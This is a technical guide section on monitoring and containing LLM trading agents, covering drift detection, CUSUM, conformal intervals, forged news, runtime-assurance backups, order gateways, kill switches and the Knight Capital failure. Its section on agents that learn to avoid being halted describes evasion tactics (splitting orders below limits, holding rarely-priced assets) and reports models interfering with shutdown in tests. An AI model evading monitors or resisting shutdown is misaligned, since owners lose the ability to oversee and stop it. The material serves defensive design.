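### Distance from the training data

The checks so far look at one number at a time, but a combination of ordinary numbers can also be strange. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which a model was built or tested, and a common measure of how unlike it is, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the inputs usually move together:

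d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current inputs, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the shares of two oil companies have a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by two standard deviations, the distance is about 2. If one rises by two standard deviations and the other falls by two, the distance is about 9, even though neither move is unusual on its own.

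*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) tested distances of this sort on a model that ranks up to 100 AI-exposed American stocks by expected return. Adding the distances to a second model, which estimates how wrong each prediction will be, made almost no difference. The stocks were similar to one another, and new inputs were rarely unusual compared with the growing history.

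A further limitation applies to any check that uses only inputs. An agent may buy shares in companies that report better profits than expected, because such shares have tended to rise. If they stop rising, the profit reports look the same as before and only the results have changed. Sanderink states this as a bound, adapting a known result from research on changing data streams. For a detector that must distinguish an old market regime from a new one using only scores computed from the inputs,

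balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates in the two regimes, and δ measures how far the input distribution has moved, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, δ is 0 and the detector does no better than chance, however sophisticated it is.

Her experiments are consistent with the bound. She measured each detector by the probability that it scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With batches of 10,000 small photographs, the average estimated error scored 0.955 when the pictures were corrupted, and exactly 0.5 when the labels changed but the pictures didn't. With the stocks, it scored only about 0.55 at picking out days when the ranking failed. It reached 0.75 on a final stretch of 84 days in 2024 because the inputs had shifted too. Real failures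 often come with a shift in inputs, so checks on inputs are still worth having, but they can't replace checks on results.

### Adding up small disappointments with CUSUM

When a strategy stops working, no single day need look alarming. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls until they become hard to explain by chance:

C₀ = 0

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − κ), with an alarm when Cₜ > h

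Here xₜ is the latest result, μ₀ is the normal average, and κ is an allowance for ordinary bad luck. Good results bring the sum down, but never below zero, so a long run of success can't hide a later failure.

Suppose the developer measures daily results in sigmas from their normal average, so that μ₀ is 0, and chooses κ = 0.5 and h = 5. Results of −1.2, −0.3 and −1.6 take the sum from 0 to 0.7, 0.5 and then 1.6. If the average result drops by one sigma and stays there, the sum grows by about half a point a day and the alarm takes about 10 days. A rule that waits for a single day below −3 sigma would take about 44 days on average. With independent, normally distributed results, the CUSUM gives a false alarm only about once in 900 days, which is less often than that rule. Heavy tails make this figure unreliable too, since a single result of −6 sigma sets off the alarm.

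Sanderink therefore set the alarm level from past data, allowing false alarms about 10% of the time. Her stock model forecasts returns over 20 trading days, so a monitor that waits for complete results is almost a month behind. She instead gave the CUSUM the results from the first five days of each forecast. In the data used for development, it detected 10 of the 21 breaks that had given no advance sign in the inputs, while the slower monitor detected 5 at the same rate of false alarms. When both detected a break, the CUSUM did so a median of 25 trading days earlier.

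That median rests on five breaks at most, and the CUSUM still missed more than half of the 21. The study is a preprint by one author, with simulated trading on a single group of stocks. When Sanderink used the slower monitor, along with some other controls, to decide when to trade, the strategy stayed out of the market on 47% of days. The worst fall in the 2024 test window shrank only from 7.4% to 6.7%, while the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, dropped from 2.73 to 1.88 over the whole period. The portfolio had often made money even when the model's ranking was poor.

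### Conformal prediction

A forecast is more useful to a monitor if it comes with a range that should contain the outcome, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such ranges, because it works with any forecasting model and doesn't assume normal returns. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the data.
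2. Use the model to forecast m further cases and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add this error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the range.

With 99 errors and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is $1.20 and the forecast is $50, the range runs from $48.80 to $51.20.

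The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old errors and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When a market becomes more volatile, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A single miss means little, because the forecasts are designed to miss one time in ten. A monitor can instead count misses over a run of forecasts. If misses are independent, six or more in 20 forecasts would happen only about 1% of the time in an unchanged market.

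Time series violate exchangeability even in calm periods, because each day depends somewhat on the one before, but split conformal prediction can still work on them. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) seeks to explain why, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) derives a small bound on the loss of coverage when dependence fades quickly. The latter identifies changes in the distribution as the main problem, and its theoretical results offer limited protection against them.

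One response is to adjust the range as misses occur. In adaptive conformal inference, the working level α changes after each forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses. In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) compared methods on 48 series with a coverage target of 90%. Split conformal prediction covered 78% of outcomes on average and only 52% on the worst series, while the adaptive version covered 88% on average and 80% on the worst series. But only seven of the series were daily financial data, and 28 were monthly inflation rates that included the 2021–23 surge.

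In financial forecasts, good average coverage can hide poor coverage when high volatility is expected. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the gap between the next day's high and low prices for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large American stocks from 2012 to 2025. Their baseline kept the latest 250 errors and already included the adaptive adjustment. It covered the intended 90.0% of outcomes in both groups. But on the 156 days that followed a reading of 30 or more on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, it covered only 76% for the funds and 78% for the stocks. These days made up about 4% of the total, so they hardly affected the average.

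This seems to be because 250 errors cover about a year, so the baseline had often discarded the errors from the last crisis before the next one began. Keeping a limited store of errors from earlier stress raised coverage on those days to 85% and 86%. Keeping all of them raised it to 90% and 91%, with ranges roughly 60% wider. Keeping old errors can help only if a new crisis resembles an old one, and the whole period contained only 13 entries into stress.

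Aich and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method and a 95% target. Their conformal ranges for daily returns on the S&P 500 covered 95.2% of outcomes from 2019 to 2025, but only 80% from February to April 2020. A standard volatility model covered about 95% in those three months. For gold, the conformal method covered 87% and the volatility model 71%, so neither was reliably better in the crisis.

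An agent that sets its position size by such a range will therefore take on too much risk just as volatility returns. The adaptive adjustment widens the range until misses become rare again, so a monitor that uses misses as an alarm should also watch the range's width. The adjustment also depends on quick feedback. An agent that forecasts the next five minutes gets it almost at once, but one that holds shares for three months may learn of a change far too late.

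### A false headline can look perfectly normal

None of these methods works well on text. Unlike a price, a sentence announcing that a chief executive has resigned has no unit, no usual range and no market in which to verify it. The bound on input-only detectors suggests that the problem is fundamental. If a forged press release is indistinguishable from a real one, no analysis of the wording will reveal the forgery, and the release will score as normal on a measure of distance from the training data.

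The Emulex hoax of August 2000 shows how obvious safeguards can fail together. A forger sent out a false press release through a distribution service where he had once worked, claiming that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. The service was genuine, so the release would have passed a check of the source's name. Established news outlets then repeated the story, so counting outlets would have seemed to confirm it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the cost to Emulex at $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, and found that three current language models sell their whole position when they read the same release.

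The price fell because people believed the story, so it could not serve as independent confirmation either. An agent that checked the news against the market would have found that the two agreed.

An agent needs evidence from a separate source, such as a filing with the regulator or a statement on the company's own website. Its framework should record where each item came from and treat ten articles based on one press release as one source. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described both recording where information comes from and comparing it across sources. Commercial products may differ, but developers often start from published designs.

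Such checks take time, and a company may confirm real bad news only after its share price has fallen, so a developer has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. For instance, a single unconfirmed story could be enough to stop the agent from opening new positions in the stock, but not enough to let it sell an existing one. The agent would then sometimes lose more when the story is true.

### Can the model's own confidence serve as a trigger?

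A developer could also have the language model output a confidence score with each order, and block any order that scores below a threshold such as 70%. This is cheap and easy to build, but the score comes from the same model and the same text as the order. If the input gives a false price of $5.00 for a $50 share, that price can distort both the decision to sell and the confidence score, which may well be high. Studies with general knowledge questions have often found that language models' confidence scores are too high, although the results depend on the model and how it is prompted. These studies are weak evidence about trading, since a trade can lose money even when the reasoning behind it is sound.

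The closest financial evidence concerns a different type of model. Sanderink's error estimates came from a program trained on past mistakes to produce them. For individual stocks, the estimates correlated modestly (0.19) with the actual errors, but they were close to useless as a warning that the whole strategy was failing. They were also highest for the stocks that the model ranked at the extremes, which produced most of the profit, so reducing positions in proportion to estimated error would have cut the best trades. A language model that gives an offhand percentage has had no such training on trading results, so its estimate is unlikely to be better.

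A developer can at least test a model's stated confidence by recording it with the result of each trade. If trades with a stated confidence of 90% make money only 55% of the time, the framework can treat 90% as 55%. This corrects the numbers, but if the model gives about 90% for every trade, they still won't distinguish good trades from bad ones. When Sanderink recalibrated her slower monitor this way, its probabilities became far more accurate, but its ability to distinguish good days from bad ones barely changed.

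Measuring agreement among several models may add little, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Until someone shows otherwise on real trades, it is reasonable to block an order when a model states low confidence, but high confidence should never override a failed check.

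## What takes over when the agent can no longer be trusted?

Once a check has failed, something other than the agent has to decide what happens to the account. Engineers who build aircraft and robots have a similar problem with controllers that are too complex to verify. Their usual solution is runtime assurance, in which a simple system monitors the complex controller while it runs and overrides it when necessary.

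### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide its work among four components:

1. The primary controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network, a human pilot or anything else that engineers can't fully verify.
2. The runtime monitor checks whether the system is approaching a safety limit.
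3. The backup controller always has a safe command ready.
4. The switching rule determines whether the primary controller's command or the backup's takes effect.

In a trading system, the language model is the primary controller and the other three components are ordinary code. Engineers need to verify only that code. Because the proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, they don't have to repeat it when the provider updates the language model. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to supplement some existing confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. A backup that had to rescue an account ten times a day would probably cost more than the agent earned.

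The designer also has to decide when the primary controller regains control. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the monitor clears, so it can switch back and forth near the limit. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval. Latching is usually the better choice for a trading account because each reversal incurs fees and market impact.

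Some backups only get the system out of danger, while others finish the job in a simpler way. An account that holds shares may need only the first kind, but a firm that has promised to buy a fixed amount of foreign currency by Friday needs the second, because the obligation remains after the agent fails.

### Switching while there is still a way out

The architecture works only if the switch happens while the backup can still reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, so it has broken no safety rule, but no controller can stop it in time. With brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the backup would have to take over about 125 metres from the wall.

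NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, add the time that the monitor needs to notice the danger. In one of their examples, two drones fly toward each other along the same line. The backup controller moves one of them sideways, and it has to take over before the distance between them falls to

D + 2V × (τ + √(2D/A))

Here D is the separation the drones must keep, V is the top speed of each drone, τ is the longest time between two checks, and A is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time it takes to move D metres sideways. If D is 50 metres, V is 15 metres per second, A is 4 metres per second squared and the monitor checks once a second, the distance is 50 + 30 × (1 + 5), or 230 metres. A monitor that waited until the drones were 60 metres apart would act before they broke the 50-metre limit, but too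 late to stop them from breaking it.

Slagel and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the general design while treating the primary controller as a black box. To apply the design to a particular system, an engineer has to prove three things. First, the system starts in a safe state. Second, whatever the primary controller does between two checks, the system stays safe and the backup can still take over. Third, the backup keeps the system safe from any such point. The second proof requires a limit on what the primary controller can do, which in the example is the drones' top speed. A language model that can send orders of any size has no such limit unless other software imposes one.

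### The F-16's ground-collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft told him three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

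Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex system with a human pilot as the primary controller. The software continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path enters a safety buffer above the terrain, the system takes over, and it returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. It has only one manoeuvre, a roll and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, so engineers could verify it in advance. Pilots already knew the manoeuvre from training.

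The designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt it.
2. Do not interfere. It must not act during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover.

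The system's record is good, though nearly all of it comes from the organisations that built or operate it. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, a true failure rate above about 0.2% would be unlikely. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) gives the same totals. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the company's Israeli branch says "at least" that many were saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. None of these sources reports how many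 such crashes happened despite the system.

A trading backup can use the same order of priorities. To do no harm, it should never sell more shares than the account holds or act on an unconfirmed price, and it should wait if the exchange has suspended trading in the stock. To avoid interfering, it should leave the agent alone until the switching rule requires action, since an owner who loses money to unnecessary switches may disable the monitor.

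### A gateway between the model and the market

In a trading system, a program called an order gateway limits what the primary controller, the model, can do. The model only proposes orders, and each one must pass through the gateway to reach the broker. The gateway gets the brokerage account's positions from the broker and holds the account's login, so the model can't bypass it. Published designs for trading agents often lack such limits outside the model.

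Suppose a small firm lets an agent trade a $50 stock and hold up to 8,000 shares. Its gateway might make these checks:

| Check | Example of a rule | Mistake it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | No order for more than 1,000 shares | The model adds a zero to the quantity |
| Price | No purchase at more than 1% above the last confirmed price | The model offers $500 for a $50 share |
| Exposure | No more than 8,000 shares, including those on order | Several acceptable orders add up to an unacceptable position |
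| Rate | No more than 10 orders a minute | The agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending the same order |

The exposure check has to include open orders. If the account holds 6,500 shares and has an open order for 1,000 more, another order for 1,000 could take it to 8,500, so the gateway should reject it.

The gateway could instead reduce the last order to 500 shares. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters like this, which replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. This gives smooth control of a vehicle, but a reduced order can be worse than no order. If the agent has just sold one stock short and is buying another to offset the risk, a smaller purchase leaves part of the short position unprotected. It's usually simpler to reject the order and tell the agent why, though for paired trades the gateway needs to check both orders before it sends either.

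The backup controller can run in the same program as the agent, or in a separate one so that a crash doesn't disable both. Either way, it must act without calling the language model. A basic version cancels the open orders, asks the broker what the account holds, and then follows fixed rules, such as selling 500 shares at a time within a price limit.

These checks don't test whether a trade is good. An agent that buys 1,000 shares of a failing company at the market price passes all of them. It can lose money all day within its limits, so the switching rule has to detect such losses.

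### When to trip

Many developers would set a $5,000 loss limit by halting the agent when it has lost $5,000. By then the limit is already broken, because getting out costs money too. As with the drones, the rule has to include the escape and the delay:

trip when loss so far + cost of reaching the safe state + possible loss during the reaction time ≥ limit

Suppose the firm's agent holds its full 8,000 shares, and the safe state is an account with no position. Selling them all would cost about 20 cents a share in fees, market impact and the gap between buying and selling prices, or $1,600. In the few seconds before the backup starts to sell, the price might fall another 5 cents, which adds $400. The monitor must therefore trip at

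$5,000 − $1,600 − $400 = $3,000

If the agent bought at $50, it trips when the price falls to about $49.62. If both estimates hold, the final loss is at most $5,000.

The monitor should recalculate the trip point continually, because the cost of selling changes. If buyers withdraw and the cost doubles to $3,200, the trip point drops to $1,400. An agent that has lost $2,000 must then stop at once, even though its position and the share price haven't changed.

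The gateway should apply the same rule to each proposed order. Suppose the agent wants to double its position to 16,000 shares and the exposure check would allow it. By a common rule of thumb, market impact per share grows with the square root of the amount sold. If all selling costs grow this way, they come to about 28 cents a share, or roughly $4,500, and the possible price move adds $800. Selling the position could therefore breach the $5,000 loss limit, even if the agent had lost nothing beforehand and the account had broken no rule.

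The least reliable number in the formula is the possible loss during the reaction time, because a price can jump past every level at which the backup might have sold. If the stock closes at $50 and opens 5% lower, 8,000 shares lose $20,000 overnight. A tighter trip point doesn't prevent this, so the firm has to restrict what the agent holds overnight, in this case to fewer than 2,000 shares to keep the loss from a 5% drop within the limit. The formula also assumes that selling everything is the safe response, which is not always true.

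### A ladder of degraded modes

Many faults don't justify withdrawing all the agent's authority. A developer can define intermediate modes, much as an Airbus changes from normal to alternate law, and have the gateway enforce them. For the firm's agent, the ladder might look like this:

| Mode | Example of a trigger | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full authority within the gateway's limits | All checks pass | The agent makes bad trades that look normal |
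| Smaller size: orders of up to 250 shares | A second feed confirms an unusually large price move | Small losses add up, and existing positions keep their full size |
| Approval per trade | A CUSUM alarm on results, or an order for an asset the developer never tested | The person is asleep or approves without reading, or the price moves in the meantime |
| Position-reducing orders only | The news feed fails, or the loss reaches half the trip point | The agent sells at a bad time or sells the wrong holding |
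| No orders from the agent | The price feed fails, the agent's record disagrees with the broker's, or the loss reaches the trip point | Existing positions still gain and lose value, and the backup may be unable to trade |

The gateway moves straight to the mode that the most serious fault requires. It should not return to a less restricted mode just because the trigger has cleared, for the same reason that the backup should latch.

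Castrejon describes a similar use of smaller limits at the US Air Force's test pilot school. Two aircraft there fly experimental software within limits narrower than their real capabilities, and a human pilot takes over if the software exceeds them. The margin gives the pilot room to recover the aircraft. Smaller orders similarly make an account's positions cheaper to exit, but only those the agent builds after it starts placing smaller orders.

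Position-reducing orders are hard to define. If an account holds 60 shares, an order to sell 100 would leave it short by 40, and two open orders to sell 60 each could leave it short by 60. The gateway must therefore compare the total of all open sell orders with the position the broker reports. Reducing a position can also add risk if that position offsets another, as when an agent owns one oil company's shares and is short another's. In such cases the gateway should measure the risk of the whole account.

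Orders sent before a change of mode can still execute afterward. An open order to buy 1,000 shares stays at that size when the limit drops to 250, and it stays open when the agent loses the right to buy. When the mode changes, the gateway should check every open order against the new limits and cancel any that break them.

### Heartbeat timers and cancel-on-disconnect

The ladder works only while the software that enforces it is running. Engineers detect crashes with a heartbeat timer, which makes another program act if the watched program's regular signal doesn't arrive in time. Lobstar Wilde had a regular signal, but no timer to check for it.

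The agent should send its heartbeat signal only after it finishes a full round of work, including the comparison with the broker's records. If a separate timer sends the signal, it can continue while the agent is stuck.

If the gateway crashes or loses its connection, only the broker or the exchange can cancel the open orders. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a timer that cancels all of a customer's orders unless the customer's software keeps renewing it. Its documentation recommends setting the timer to 60 seconds and renewing it every 15 to 30 seconds. If the gateway renews the timer every 20 seconds and then crashes, the orders stay open for another 40 to 60 seconds.

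CME, which runs large American futures exchanges, offers a service called cancel-on-disconnect. According to its documentation, the exchange cancels a customer's day orders when the connection fails unexpectedly, but leaves in place orders that are valid until the customer cancels them. A frozen program can keep its connection open, so this service misses some failures that would be caught by a timer the program must keep renewing.

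Two timers make sense because a language model may take longer than a minute to answer. The gateway can allow the agent several minutes between signals while renewing the exchange's timer itself every 20 seconds. If the agent freezes, the gateway takes over, and if the gateway fails, the exchange cancels the orders. Neither exchange service closes positions, and cancelling orders can leave a position less protected, since a stop-loss order waiting at the exchange may be cancelled too.

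### Strategies without a reliable backup

A verified backup is easy to describe for an agent that owns shares of a large company, but much harder for one that has bought a token on one exchange and sold it short on another to profit from the price difference. If the first exchange goes offline, closing the short position leaves the account fully exposed to a fall in the token's price, while keeping it risks a margin call on the second exchange. An agent that sells options can lose money at an accelerating rate as the price moves, and the options become more expensive to buy back as the need to do so becomes more urgent.

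Robotics has the same difficulty. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to use an unverified backup controller. In each round, the backup proposes a plan that begins with the primary controller's next command and ends somewhere safe. A trusted program simulates the plan. If the simulated plan stays safe, the program stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the simulation takes too long, the program continues with the last plan that passed.

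A trading gateway could similarly refuse any purchase for which it can't find an acceptable exit. But the method requires an accurate model of the system and a plan that remains safe indefinitely after its last step. A car parked at the roadside meets the second condition, and so does an account that holds only cash. The first is harder to meet in trading, because the plan assumes that someone will buy the shares, and a stored plan can become useless when buyers withdraw. The proof therefore holds for a trading account only if the market is no worse than the backup plan assumes.

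Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the whole job, because every added component can fail or give an attacker another way in. A firm that only wants to buy the same fund every month can use ordinary code instead of a language model with a backup.

### When the monitor sees the same false price

A monitor that uses the agent's price feed can fail along with the agent. If the feed freezes while the price falls, the monitor calculates no loss and never trips. A false low price can make the backup sell everything, much as it would trigger a stop-loss.

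Auto GCAS has a similar dependency. After a Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that the system might not have helped if the aircraft's mission computer had failed, because it relies on that computer's data.

Auto GCAS is designed to stop intervening when a component it needs fails, which is sensible because a pilot is normally still flying the aircraft. But a trading agent may have no one else watching it, so it should lose the authority to open positions if its monitor loses reliable data. Until a second source confirms the price, the backup can safely do no more than cancel orders that would add to the position and alert the owner.

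### Agents that learn to avoid being halted

An agent that learns from its own profits may learn to avoid halts because they reduce those profits. Suppose one strategy earns $50 a day and never trips the monitor, while another earns $80 on days it trades but is halted half the time. The second averages $40 a day, so the agent learns to prefer the first. The owner may welcome this if the halts reflect real danger. But the agent could also raise its profit by evading the monitor, for example by splitting a large order into pieces just below the size limit, or by buying assets whose prices update so rarely that losses appear late.

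Orseau and Armstrong formalized the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get a higher reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. As a result, the robot underestimates the reward for going outside and starts to stay indoors even in good weather.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. When a stop condition holds, there is a probability θ that a fixed interruption policy chooses the action instead. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best without them.

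Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q of the long-term value of each action a in each state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, γ weights future rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. Suppose the agent can go on trading, worth $80, or stop, worth nothing, and the monitor forces it to stop half the time. Q-learning uses $80 for the new state, while Sarsa averages $40 and so learns to avoid states in which halts are common. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa is not but can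 be made so with a small change.

One condition is that the agent still gets to try every action often enough. On its nth visit to a state, for example, it might explore with probability 1/√n and escape interruption with probability 1/√n. The probability of both is 1/n, and these probabilities add up to infinity over infinitely many visits, so the agent never stops learning even as interruption becomes almost certain.

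The result doesn't transfer easily to a language model behind a gateway. In the theory, an interruption changes the agent's action without appearing as part of its environment. But a gateway that replies "order rejected, above 1,000 shares" puts the interruption into the text that the model reads next. Many trading agents use models that don't learn from their own trades, but their notes can still record that smaller orders get through.

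Some countermeasures don't depend on the theory. The gateway can count the total bought over an hour as well as the size of each order, so the agent gains nothing by splitting a large order into small ones. Developers who train or select agents by profit can leave out the time the agents spend halted, as long as they still count the losses that led to the halt. In artificial tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the agent should also have no access to the gateway's settings, login or off switch.

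## Why is it hard to say what "stopped" means for software that holds positions?

When the brokerage Knight Capital stopped a faulty trading program in 2012, it held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy. The final cost of the mistake depended on what happened to those shares next.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. According to the American securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the accident began with Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg once counted the shares executed for each customer order and stopped when the order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS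 and didn't test Power Peg again.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a retail trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and no one checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

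When trading began, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. The server had no count of what it had already traded, so it kept sending new orders for every customer order it received. The defective code processed only 212 customer orders, but they led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so those servers began to run the old Power Peg code too. Restoring the previous version is a common first response to a failed update, but here that version contained the fault. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

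By the time the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Together, these positions totaled $6.65 billion and had grown by roughly $150 million a minute.

A fall in the whole market would have done little harm, because gains on the short side would have offset most of the losses. But if the shares Knight owned had fallen by 1% and those it owed had risen by 1%, it would have lost about $66 million. Prices were likely to move that way, because Knight's buying had helped to push some prices up, its selling had pushed others down, and both effects tend to fade once the orders end. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

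Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined positions. The SEC order doesn't split this figure into losses before and after the program stopped. A kill switch pressed in the 45th minute would still have left the firm with $6.65 billion in positions to deal with. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

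Positions are the most visible remainder, but a halted agent can leave several other things that change without it.

| What remains | What can happen while the agent is off | What would contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An open order | An order to buy 100 shares at $48 executes hours later, as the price falls through $48 | An expiry time on the order, or a timer at the exchange |
| An order of unknown status | The broker's reply never arrived, so the account may hold 100 shares that the agent's record lacks | A query to the broker, using the order's own number |
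| A half-finished transaction | The agent has bought one stock but not yet sold the other one short | A stored rule for completing or reversing it |
| A loan | $10,000 borrowed at 8% a year costs about $2.20 a day, and a large enough fall in price brings a margin call | Spare cash, or a smaller position |
| An option close to expiry | The option turns into shares, or into an obligation to deliver them | An instruction to the broker before the expiry date |
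| A message to another agent | The other agent goes on buying toward a target that no longer makes sense | An expiry time on the message |

Options can make a halted account riskier overnight, even if it places no new orders. A call option is the right to buy shares, usually 100 per contract, at a fixed price until a set date. In the United States, the clearing house automatically exercises any option worth at least one cent per share at expiry, unless the broker instructs it otherwise. Suppose an agent pays $2,000 for ten call options with a fixed price of $50 and then halts. While the account holds only the options, it can't lose more than $2,000 on them. If the stock closes at $50.50 on the expiry date, a Friday, the account buys 1,000 shares for $50,000. If the stock opens at $45 on Monday, the account has lost $5,000 on the shares, plus the $2,000 it paid for the options. Many brokers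 would sell the options before expiry if the account couldn't pay for the shares, but the owner should know the broker's policy beforehand.

The last row of the table matters more as firms divide work among several agents. If a research agent tells a trading agent to hold 400 shares and then halts, the trading agent has a valid instruction that nobody will withdraw. Something similar happened at Knight without any AI. One part of its order system had recorded the customer orders as filled, but SMARS never received this information and kept trying to fill them. An instruction should therefore state how long it is valid, and the receiving program should ignore it after that.

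### Cancelling half of a trade

Suppose an agent predicts that oil company A's stock will do better than oil company B's. It buys 200 shares of A at $50 and sends an order to short 200 shares of B at the same price. If the oil price drops and both stocks fall by 6%, the account loses $600 on A and gains $600 on B. The agent profits only if A does better than B.

Suppose the purchase of A executes, but the monitor trips before the sale of B executes. The kill switch cancels the open order for B. The account then holds $10,000 of A with no protection, so the same 6% fall costs $600.

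The effect on ordinary days is also easy to calculate. If each stock typically moves 2% a day and the two have a correlation of 0.9, the typical daily gain or loss is

with both positions: $10,000 × 2% × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ $89

with A alone: $10,000 × 2% = $200

Cancelling an order has more than doubled the risk, even though it sounds like the most cautious thing a program can do. The kill function that European law requires trading firms to have would have the same result, because it also cancels orders and leaves positions unchanged.

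A gateway can limit the damage if it records the two orders as one transaction and tracks how much of each has executed. The record then shows the backup controller that the order for B protects the position in A. The controller could be allowed to complete the short sale of B if it can confirm the price, and to sell A otherwise. The agent can also start with the stock that is harder to trade, so that there is nothing to undo if the first step fails. Better still, some exchanges accept certain pairs as a single order that executes on both sides or not at all.

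### Retries and duplicate orders

Software engineers have long had to deal with interrupted work, and their methods help with some of these remainders.

If an agent sends an order to buy 100 shares and gets no reply for ten seconds, the order may be lost or still in transit, or the broker may have executed it and the reply was lost. An agent that tries again could end up with 200 shares. The usual solution is to make the request idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. A request to set the position to 100 shares is idempotent by nature, unlike a request to buy 100 shares.

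The gateway can make a purchase idempotent by giving each order a unique number and saving that number to disk before it sends the order. If the same number arrives twice, a broker that supports this method returns the status of the first order instead of creating a second. The gateway should assign the number because a language model that rewrites the order might change the quantity and use a new number, and the broker would then treat it as a separate purchase.

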